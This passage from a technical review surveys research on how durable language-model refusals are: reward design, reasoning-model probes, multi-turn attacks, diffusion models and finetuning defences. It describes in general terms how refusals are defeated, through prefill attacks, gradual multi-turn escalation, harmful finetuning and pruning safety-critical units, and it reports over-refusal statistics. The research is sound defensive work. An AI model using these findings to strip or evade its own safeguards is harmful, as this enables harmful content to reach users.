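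OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different approach. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a refusal that suggests alternatives, and a "safe-completion", which gives general guidance but leaves out the operational details. In reinforcement learning, each response receives a score for helpfulness, h, and one for safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

For the novelist, a scene with working instructions for fraud might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A tense scene that mentions fake expense reports but not how to get them past the software might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. The last response is what the novelist needed, but a model that could only choose between complying and refusing would not produce it.

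Multiplying the two scores does allow some safety to be traded for helpfulness. A response with a mild violation that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.85 for safety would earn a reward of 0.85 and beat the safer scene.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained for safe completion or refusal. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. The remaining unsafe responses also tended to be less serious. On biology questions, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, though those two models differ in many other ways.

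A model can grade content and still refuse clearly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the boundary between requests the model accepts and those it refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI graded finished answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests, with no forced openings or inserted text. Their results support giving the model a better target, but a model could learn that target and still stop following it after 500 tokens of harmful text it didn't write. Developers could combine the two ideas by using the same reward for what a model writes after it backtracks, so that the bookkeeper's scene continues without the instructions.

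## Reasoning models, later turns and diffusion models

Most tests of whether a safety decision lasts use one request and one response, written from left to right. Many current systems work differently, and each difference creates new points where the decision can fail. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, a chatbot may reply dozens of times in one conversation, and a diffusion language model fills in words at scattered positions in its response.

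### Where a reasoning model decides

A reasoning model writes its thinking, also called its chain of thought, between two special markers and gives its answer after the second. A decision to refuse therefore has to stay in force through a long stretch of the model's own text and then through the switch from thinking to answering.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to predict from a hidden state whether a model would refuse, then ran it on every token of the thinking. In weakly protected models, including small ones trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the thinking and fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the thinking. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Two better-protected models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff.

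The probe's training data makes the stretch of high scores hard to interpret. The examples of refusal were harmful requests and the examples of compliance were ordinary conversations, so a high score may mean only that the model recognises harm, which it can do without being inclined to refuse. A small study of medical requests, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), found signs of concern whether the model went on to refuse or give in, but it found signs of refusal in the output of all 14 cases where the model refused and none of the six where it gave in.

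Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, used a probe at the first token of the thinking to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Across four models, its AUROC (the chance of scoring a random refused request above a random answered one) ranged from 0.840 to 0.948, where guessing gives 0.5. They also tested harmful and harmless requests separately, so the result doesn't depend on telling dangerous subjects from safe ones. A probe given only the first word, and not the hidden state, did little better than guessing.

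They also cut the thinking off at various points and sampled eight answers from each. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, 4q(1 − q) is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After 20% of the thinking, the average of this value was below 0.2 in every model. If one answer differs from the other seven, the value is 0.44, so more than half of the chains cut off at that point must have led to the same outcome all eight times. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought contained an apparent change of mind about refusing, but 71% to 92% of those changes had no significant effect on the answer.

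*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought affects its answer. Each of four models wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers to the same request varied much less when the chain was fixed, so the chain does affect the answer.

To find out which part of the chain of thought matters, researchers chose requests where different chains led to different outcomes and had the model generate a new continuation after each sentence. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

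| Study | Models | Method | Where the outcome seems to be settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Ten or so, including R1-Distill 7B and 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking | A probe at every token of the thinking | At the end, in weakly protected models |
| Ri and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B | A probe at the first token, and repeated answers from shortened thinking | Mostly before or near the start |
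| Yamaguchi and colleagues | R1-Distill 7B and 8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B | Repeated thinking and answers from fixed openings | In the first sentence for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gradually for GPT-OSS-20B |

### How far the studies agree

The last two studies seem to disagree about GPT-OSS-20B because they measure different things. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the request and that token. If a model always opens its thinking with "Okay", the state is the same for every chain of thought on a given request, so the probe must make the same prediction for all of them. It can still predict which requests the model usually refuses. When the model refuses a request only some of the time, the probe can't predict which chains will lead to a refusal, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose requests of this kind. It seems likely that most outcomes are settled early and that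 the thinking matters mainly in borderline cases.

The disagreement over R1-Distill-Llama-8B is harder to resolve. Yin and colleagues find that its refusal signal drops at the end of its thinking, while Yamaguchi and colleagues find that the first sentence often decides the outcome. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared this model with an ordinary chat model from the same family and found that the reasoning model's refusal signal fell at the first token of its thinking. The signal also fell there on harmless requests, so this drop is partly due to how the model starts to think.

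The early account seems more convincing because Yamaguchi and colleagues changed the opening and saw the outcome change. Yin and colleagues also have causal evidence, since switching off the 3% of attention heads that suppressed refusal most brought the ASR below 10%. But the heads appear to have stayed off throughout the response, so this doesn't establish that the damage happens at the cliff. Running all of these tests on the same requests would help settle the question.

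Once a reasoning model has written its thinking, that thinking helps keep the model to its decision. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, pushed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's hidden states away from refusal. This reversed 39% of refusals when the original thinking stayed in the context and 70% when they removed it. When the model rewrote its thinking during the push, 94% reversed, and the new thinking alone preserved about half of that effect after the push stopped. This resembles autoregressive consistency, with the chain of thought acting as a very long opening.

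For a safety decision to last, the model would also need to notice when its thinking has become harmful and correct it. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that current reasoning models rarely do this. Their thinking usually either stays safe throughout or becomes harmful and remains so.

### Remedies for reasoning models

Yin and colleagues use the cliff to choose training data. For each candidate example, they subtract the final refusal score from the highest score during the thinking, then train on the examples with the largest drops. Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples lowered the ASR on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8-billion-parameter R1 model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model. Training on the full dataset lowered it slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%. The main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen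 examples, so the selection method may account for less of the improvement than the small amount of data suggests. The comparison also omits over-refusal.

In *First Token Matters*, Yang and colleagues train one new token, SafeToken, without changing the model's weights. The software inserts it just before the thinking. For the 8-billion-parameter R1 model, only 4,096 numbers have to be learned. That model's ASR on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 2.2%, while over-refusal on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time. Results were worse for the 7-billion-parameter model, where over-refusal rose from 13.2% to 37.2%. The token's position matters a great deal. When the researchers instead trained a token for the start of the user's request, the larger model's ASR was 41.9%, higher than with no token.

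Ri and colleagues tested nine other published defences on four models, using requests chosen to be difficult. None of the 36 combinations reduced both ASR and over-refusal. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safe reasoning that it wrote itself, reduced Qwen3-8B's ASR from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which uses reasoning written by another model, raised GPT-OSS-20B's ASR from 26.5% to 71.7%. Most of these methods seem to change how willing a model is to refuse without making it better at telling which requests it should refuse.

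### When the conversation continues

In a conversation, every reply becomes part of the context for the next one. A user with ordinary access can't write the opening of a response, but can persuade the model to write text with a similar effect. Suppose the novelist asks for the bookkeeper's scene and then asks for a little more realism in each later message. Each request may seem like a small step from text the model has already written.

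In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. As the conversations went on, a classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, even though the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that earlier concessions influence later replies, although a harmless-looking message like "go on" can still be a request for harmful text. The size of the decline is uncertain because the study used only two requests and one judge.

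A firm refusal at the start of a conversation may not help much. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), users clarified what they wanted over several turns, and conversations reached similar levels of harm regardless of how safe the first reply was. In the paper's statistical model, however, a safer first reply predicts a safer conversation.

Later turns can also make monitoring harder. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that a model's internal representation of harm shifts during a conversation and often no longer matches the one obtained from single requests. A developer who trains a probe on single requests should therefore test it on long conversations before relying on it.

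### A written decision before each reply

*ShallowDefend* makes the model decide again at every turn whether to comply. Before each reply, the model writes one line about the user's intent and another with its decision, either "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", then bases the reply on both. For the shop owner, it might write that the user wants to catch an employee who is filing fake expense reports, followed by "COMPLY".

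The researchers trained this with reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. The model earned a reward of 1 if the decision on the last turn was correct and a reply followed it, and 0 otherwise. Software can check this without a judge, because the researchers know which conversations are harmful. The second condition is necessary because a model could otherwise earn the reward by writing "REFUSE" and nothing more. The results were:

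| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack sets | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 56.8% |

The safety gains are large, but both trained models refuse more than half of the harmless requests in XSB, so the paper understates over-refusal when it calls it "somewhat higher".

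The decision line matters most for safety. The researchers trained a version of Llama without it, using a judge's verdict as the reward, and that version was less safe than the original model against human-written attacks. Removing the line about intent reduced safety much less.

Another test overwrote the decision at the last turn of 104 attacks. Forcing "REFUSE" made every reply safe, even in models that had been prompted but not trained. Forcing "COMPLY" made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones mostly still refused. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision.

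A harder test forced "REFUSE" and then inserted the opening of a harmful answer. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a few tokens. The trained Llama's safety lasted longer and declined gradually, but the trained Qwen3 was no safer than its untrained version when the insertions were longer.

A visible commitment holds up better against an attacker who controls only the user's messages, which is the threat *ShallowDefend* is designed for. It is still a weak point if the attacker can write in the model's reply, though ordinary safety-trained models already have one in their first few words. The visible label is useful because software can read it, log it and compare it with a guard's verdict.

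The tests don't include an attacker who adapts to the defence, because the researchers replayed fixed scripts. The model also decides only once per reply, so after a correct "COMPLY" it has no later chance to stop the bookkeeper's instructions in the fourth paragraph.

### Keeping the decision outside the reply

Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, put the first decision in a separate classifier, which reads the model's hidden states and sorts each input into one of three groups:

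- If it is clearly harmful, the software returns a fixed refusal.
- If it seems harmless, a "twin" of the model answers. The twin has had extra training on Qi and colleagues' recovery examples.
- If the classifier is unsure, the original model and the twin write the answer together.

In the third case, the software compares the two models' next-token probabilities at every step. Suppose the original gives a compliant word 0.9 and a refusal word 0.1, while the twin gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The cosine similarity between these pairs is about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical probabilities. If the similarity is below a threshold, the software uses only the twin's probabilities to choose the token. Otherwise, it blends the two sets. SafeDecoding, by contrast, combines its two models only for the first two tokens.

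On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the full system reduced the ASR for prefill attacks of 10, 20 and 40 tokens from between 68.5% and 81.5% to between 3.3% and 5.5%. The twin alone reduced it to 0.6% at every length. The classifier doesn't help here because it often misclassifies prefill attacks as harmless. The full system did better than the twin against DeepInception, with an ASR of 0% compared with 6.6%.

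Fang and colleagues tested *SafeThinker* on ordinary chat models with single requests. Despite its name, it is not a defence for reasoning models, and they leave longer conversations to future work. They also did not test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Diffusion models and the order of words

A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks, called masks. At each step, it predicts a token for every position, and the software fixes some of those predictions and leaves the other positions masked. The model then predicts again, taking the fixed tokens into account. This process, called denoising, repeats until no masks remain. An early step might fix "sorry" near the start of the response and a full stop near the end.

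A token can therefore be early in two senses. It can come near the start of the text, or the software can settle it in one of the first steps. These are the same in a left-to-right model, where later words can't influence earlier ones as they can in a diffusion model.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, separated the two by fixing a short phrase before denoising began and varying its place in a 128-token response. They tested two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, on StrongREJECT. The ASRs were:

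| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | At the start | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, compliant phrase | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained, compliant phrase | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

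Position still matters most for Dream, but for LLaDA, a compliant phrase three quarters of the way through the response raised the attack success rate (ASR) from about 1% to almost 30%. Protecting only the opening words would miss this vulnerability.

The researchers then looked for refusal words among the model's top predictions while the first 16 positions were still masked. These words appeared even in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and 96% of Dream's. In safe answers, the refusal signal stayed above a set level for an average of 21.28 consecutive steps in LLaDA and 18.77 in Dream, compared with only 7.41 and 4.86 steps in unsafe answers. The software fixed a refusal word in place in at least 98% of the safe answers but in no more than 4.1% of the unsafe ones.

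Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured it. They stopped counting when the software fixed the token, so a refusal signal has less time to last in an answer that quickly fills with compliant words. A separate experiment provides better evidence that timing matters. The researchers fixed a refusal word at a chosen step if the model was already predicting one. Doing this very early made the base models safer, but it had little effect after about the eighth step.

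Refusal-Aware Early Commitment fixes a refusal word in place before the refusal signal can fade. During the early steps, it adds up the probabilities of refusal words and of compliant words at each of the first positions. It fixes the refusal word when three conditions hold for three steps in a row: the refusal total is high enough, it exceeds the compliant total by a set margin, and a refusal word is among the top candidates.

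The method requires no training. On HarmBench, the attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 5.25% for Dream and from 28.75% to 23.25% for LLaDA. Under DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models, it fell from 26.5% to 12.75% for Dream and from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA. Scores on maths problems and news classification barely changed, but neither test measures how often the method would refuse the shop owner.

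The method makes an early refusal last, which is only part of what a persistent decision requires. Once the software fixes a token in these models, later steps can't change it, even if it is a mistaken "sorry" in the shop owner's answer or part of harmful instructions in the novelist's scene. To correct either mistake, the software would have to mask the affected words again and let the model refill them.

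## Protecting the decision when the model is finetuned

A model's refusals depend on its weights, and finetuning changes the weights. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. What a defender can do about this depends on who supplies the data, who runs the training and who runs the model afterwards:

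| Situation | What the other party controls | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|
| A customer finetunes on harmless data through a provider's service | The training data | The training method, any added safety examples and the software that serves the model |
| A customer finetunes on harmful data through a provider's service | The training data, chosen to weaken refusals | The same things, but against someone trying to defeat them |
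| Someone holds the weights | Everything | Nothing beyond what the developer did before release |

A well-meaning company that has downloaded a model can also use a protective training method, but nobody can make an attacker use one.

### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Suppose an accounting firm finetunes a chat model to turn receipts into expense reports. Chat models tend to open helpful answers with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the firm's examples start with the report itself. The model assigns low probability to the first few tokens of these examples, so those tokens produce large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting large updates also disrupt refusals, which depend on the same few positions.

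The timing of the damage fits this explanation. Finetuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, writing database queries and summarising chats, brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 13.6% and 22.1% respectively after ten steps. The rates rose only to 14.9% and 25.5% over more than 600 steps.

### Limiting how far the opening can move

Qi and colleagues designed a training loss that lets the model learn a new task but restricts changes to the first five tokens of its responses:

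L = −Σ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log(pₜ/qₜ))

The sum runs over the tokens of a training answer. Its terms are:

- pₜ is the probability that the model being finetuned gives to token t, and qₜ is the probability the original model gives it.
- log(pₜ/qₜ) measures how much more likely finetuning has made the token. It starts at zero.
- σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). As the token becomes more likely, −log σ flattens out, so raising the probability further barely reduces the loss.
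- βₜ controls how soon the loss flattens. A large value means a tight limit.
- 2/βₜ makes the first gradient the same size as in ordinary finetuning.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (pₜ/qₜ)^βₜ)

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times as likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. A harmful opening that starts with a probability of one in a million can therefore become ten times as likely and still almost never appear. The constraint restricts harmless openings less. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can at most double, so its weight never falls below 0.4, even when β is 2.

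The weight is exactly 1 at the start, so the loss offers no protection during the first steps, when most of the damage from harmless data occurs. Qi and colleagues therefore add a warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Their ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat separates the two measures:

| Finetuning data | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss, warmup | Constrained loss | Constrained loss, warmup |
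|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 44.8% | 69.6% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.5% | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| Chat summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI after finetuning, and the third row uses requests that contain the trigger. Warmup alone does almost as well as the full method when the finetuning data is harmless, but the constraint makes a large difference when the data is harmful. The paper's main comparison doesn't show how much warmup contributes, because it compares the constrained loss with warmup to the ordinary loss without it. A provider whose customers are all honest could get most of the benefit from warmup alone.

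The constraint usually made finetuning only slightly less useful to the customer. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 25.5% to 37.4% with the constraint and to 41.7% under ordinary finetuning. On Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the constraint caused no such loss of accuracy, and the attack success rate after training on harmful answers was 1.9% instead of 81.6%.

Tightening the limit on every token protects against harmful finetuning but also makes useful finetuning fail. With β at 2 for every token, the attack success rate after training on harmful answers was 0.5%, but maths accuracy after training on maths problems was 2.1%, far below its starting level. A customer's task is mostly in the later tokens, so the provider can constrain them only loosely.

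### What an intact opening leaves exposed

The constraint keeps the opening of a response close to the original model's, but five-token prefill attacks already succeeded against the original Llama-2-7B-Chat 42.1% of the time. Preserving its openings can't make the model better at recovering from harmful text later in the response. The loose limit on later tokens might even let harmful data weaken that recovery. Qi and colleagues' finetuning tests don't measure this because they don't interfere with the responses during generation.

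Qi and colleagues tried combining the two methods by training a model on recovery examples and then constraining the finetuning. Across all their tests, the combination gave no consistent improvement. After finetuning on harmful answers with the ordinary loss, the recovery-trained model had an attack success rate of 55.2%, which was better than the original model's 88.9% but still poor. With the constrained loss and warmup, the rate was 5.2%, about the same as without recovery training.

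After finetuning on harmless data, the recovery-trained model had an ASR of at most 3.8% on the three tasks, even with the ordinary loss. This suggests that the protection from recovery training lasts when customers finetune the model without harmful intent.

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports a contrary result for a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9b-it. Finetuning the model for 50 steps on Alpaca, a harmless set of instructions and answers, cut its refusal rate after 100 tokens of harmful text from 90% to 10%.

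The studies used different models, but the difference between their tests may be enough to explain the conflicting results. Qi and colleagues sent plain requests, which the model can refuse in its first few words. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests whether the model can still stop after it has begun a harmful response. Finetuning may destroy that ability while leaving the model able to refuse at the start. If so, a provider that checks a finetuned model only with plain requests would miss the loss.

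Another approach constrains the probabilities of particular tokens throughout a response. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared an aligned Qwen2.5-7B with its base model on refusals and ranked tokens by how much more likely alignment had made them. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and a comma. During finetuning, an extra loss term keeps the probabilities of the top tokens at every position close to their values before finetuning. The probabilities of other tokens can change largely freely.

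To test whether these tokens matter, Wang and colleagues added 5 to the logits of the top 50 at every step. The ASR on JailbreakBench fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas boosting 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. The drop could overstate how much the tokens matter, because a model that keeps being pushed towards "I" and "cannot" may write nonsense, which also counts as a failed attack. Blocking the 50 tokens is a cleaner test, and it raised the ASR only to 41.5%.

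Matching the original model is also less effective when the training data is harmful. Once the original model has read "First, create fake", it is less likely to refuse, so there is little refusal behavior left to copy. Wang and colleagues therefore mix in predictions that the original model makes from the response alone. Those predictions are still conditioned on the harmful words, so this may be only a partial solution. With up to 10% harmful data, their method had ASRs of 5.75% to 9.27% on StrongREJECT and 13.50% to 29.50% on HarmBench.

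### Freezing the parts that carry safety

Li and Kim protect parts of the network instead of parts of the response. If safety training teaches a simple choice, they reason, a small number of the model's units should be enough to carry it. (A unit here is a single neuron or channel.)

To find these units, they score each one on two sets of text, one testing safety and the other general usefulness. The score is the variance of the unit's activation across the examples, multiplied by the squared size of the weights that pass it on. A unit that barely varies, or that later units mostly ignore, gets a low score. Comparing the two scores sorts the units into four groups:

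| Group | Safety score | Usefulness score | Share of Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | High | Low | 1.3% |
| Utility-critical | Low | High | 13.3% |
| Complex | High | High | 70.6% |
| Redundant | Low | Low | 14.8% |

Li and Kim set the size of each group by pruning, which means deleting units and seeing what the model can no longer do. Deleting the safety-critical 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its average ASR from 10% to 66%, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tasks fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deleting 1.4% raised the ASR from 15.5% to 86.5%. They claim that safety relies on these units, without claiming that the units contain all of it.

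Li and Kim then finetuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another harmless instruction dataset, and sorted the units again. More than half of the safety-critical units had become complex, and some complex units had become utility-critical. They conclude that the model learns a new task partly by taking over units that used to serve safety, so they freeze those units' weights during finetuning.

The table gives the share of HEx-PHI responses that GPT-4 rated as highly harmful:

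| Model and finetuning data | Before | Ordinary finetuning | Safety-critical and 6% of complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | 7.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.3% | 18.8% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Alpaca | 3.0% | 23.0% | 19.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 3.0% | 37.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |

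Freezing helps in every row, but only partly. Even with the strongest freeze, finetuning on Alpaca made Llama-2-7B-Chat 15 times as likely to give a highly harmful response, and finetuning on Dolly made Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost eight times as likely to do so. Both datasets are harmless, and the main results include no harmful ones.

The strongest freeze also covers far more than 1.3% of the model, since safety-critical and complex units together make up about 72% of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The main results don't show what happens when only the safety-critical units are frozen, which would most directly test whether a few units are enough. Li and Kim had limited computing power, so they froze units in only the first 12 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Freezing units in all layers might improve its results.

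Freezing had little effect on what the models learned. After finetuning on Dolly, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.4% on GSM8K with freezing and 66.9% without it. The protection does not come simply from training fewer weights. LoRA, a common method, trains only a small set of added weights, yet after LoRA finetuning on Alpaca, 25.2% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses were highly harmful, a higher rate than after ordinary finetuning.

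A frozen unit can still behave differently because its input comes from units that have changed. This probably explains some of the remaining damage.

### Adding refusals to the customer's training

A provider that runs the finetuning can also mix its own safety training into every step. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li et al., 2026) describes SAFEHOLD, a method that does this even if all the customer's data is harmful, without trying to identify harmful examples.

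Before training starts, the provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal of two sentences. The same eight requests serve every customer. Each training step then minimises:

L = L(customer) + 0.6 · L(anchor) + 1.0 · L(refusal)

L(customer) is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L(anchor) is the KL divergence between the current and original models' distributions over the whole vocabulary at the first token of a response to the eight requests. L(refusal) is the average of −log p over every token of the standard refusal, so it trains the model to finish refusing as well as to start.

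Tian and colleagues had a good reason to include the whole refusal. After finetuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful coding examples, they found 32 requests for which the model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to opening with a refusal. For 22 of them, it began to refuse and then wrote harmful content.

They tested the method on five models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, training each on 300 harmful examples and measuring ASRs on three sets of requests for malicious code. The averages were:

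| Safety terms during finetuning | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchor only | 71.9% |
| Anchor and the first token of the refusal | 61.7% |
| Whole refusal, no anchor | 43.3% |
| Anchor and whole refusal | 23.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that guarding the opening isn't enough. It doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues' much lower ASRs, because their loss limits five tokens on the customer's own examples, while the anchor covers one token on eight unrelated requests. Tian and colleagues compared SAFEHOLD with five other defences, but not with Qi and colleagues' loss. The best of those five left an average ASR of 47.4%.

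Before any finetuning, the five models had an average ASR of 52.0% on these requests, so the provider's eight examples made them safer than they were at the start. That is useful to a provider, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the original safety training survived.

There is reason to expect worse results elsewhere. Of the three weights tested for the refusal term, 1.0 gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on every model. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, halving this weight raised the average ASR from 34.8% to 69.7%, and doubling the weight raised the ASR to 59.2%. Each setting was trained only once, so it is unclear whether 1.0 is a good choice or did best by chance.

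The side effects are puzzling too. The undefended models, trained to comply with harmful requests, refused 59% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 4.3% before finetuning. The models with SAFEHOLD refused 2.7% and became better at writing code, although the training data consisted of general harmful instructions. I would want a replication before relying on either result.

SAFEHOLD trains the model to complete an uninterrupted refusal, but not to return to refusing after someone inserts advice on fake expense reports. A provider could add this training with little extra effort by replacing some of the standard refusals with recovery examples, but the experiments don't include this variation.

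Screening finetuning data for harmful examples in only one area isn't enough to protect a model's refusals in that area. In Tian and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, general harmful examples weakened the refusal of malicious coding requests more than harmful coding examples did.

### Choosing different safety data

The damage may also depend on how closely a customer's finetuning data resembles the data used to train the model to refuse. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*.

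They began with a simpler experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They grouped the harmless examples in Alpaca by the similarity of their hidden states and took 100 from a group whose questions ask for lists. Finetuning on these raised the share of harmful responses to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% for 100 harmless examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data and 75.0% for 100 openly harmful examples. Narrow, repetitive data can therefore make a model much less safe even when the data is harmless, and the accounting firm faces this risk.

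For the main experiment, Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from Llama-2 base models so that they could control the original safety training. They used the cosine similarity of hidden states to measure how close each safety example was to the data for a later task. They trained one model on the most similar safety examples and another on the same number of the least similar ones, then finetuned both on the later task.

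With 5,000 safety examples, the shares of harmful responses afterwards were:

| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, chat summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful answers | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, chat summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% | 53.3% |

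Less similar safety data usually made refusals more durable, by up to about ten percentage points in this table, but it did slightly worse for the smaller model trained on harmful answers. Using all the safety data (last column) beat using the least similar 5,000 examples in every row, which suggests that developers shouldn't discard safety examples to reduce similarity.

Hsiung and colleagues propose that finetuning data similar to the safety data leads the model to fit a narrow range of text, which makes its safety training fragile. They suggest that a provider with several models should measure the similarity between a customer's data and each model's safety data, then finetune the model with the lowest score. They also recommend keeping safety data private, because an attacker who has it could build a similar training set. Both ideas take few resources to add to a finetuning service,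 but the effect is too small to protect a model against harmful data by itself.

### Keeping the verdict outside the weights

All these methods try to stop finetuning from changing the model's behaviour. A provider can instead accept that the behaviour may change and keep the final check in the software that serves the model.

The header-token probe from *Any-Depth Alignment* remained effective after finetuning. After 1,000 steps on Alpaca, it still stopped more than 99% of prefill attacks with 100 harmful tokens on Gemma-2-9b-it. By contrast, the same model's trained ability to recover had mostly disappeared after 50 steps on harmless data. After finetuning on harmful data, the probe stopped about 90% of attacks on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2.

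Finetuning seems to break the link between recognising harm and refusing more easily than it removes the recognition. Tian and colleagues found that after harmful finetuning, three models complied with at least 97% of one set of malicious coding requests, yet probes on their later layers still separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.97. Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each finetuned model, so their result doesn't show that a probe trained before finetuning keeps working.

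A provider should therefore test the probe again after each finetuning job and retrain it if necessary. It should also reset the alarm threshold using the customer's own harmless responses, since the accounting firm's model will mostly write about expense reports. A guard model has an advantage because its weights are separate and the customer's finetuning doesn't change them. It can still fail if the finetuned model learns to write harmful text in a form the guard doesn't recognise.

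Verdicts from the [CLS] and red flag tokens are more vulnerable to finetuning. The operator's software reads them, but the model's weights produce them, so finetuning can change the verdict along with the response.

None of this helps once someone else has the weights, because the probe and the guard are separate from the model and work only while the operator's software runs them and acts on their results. *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges this limit and recommends the method for models that the operator hosts.

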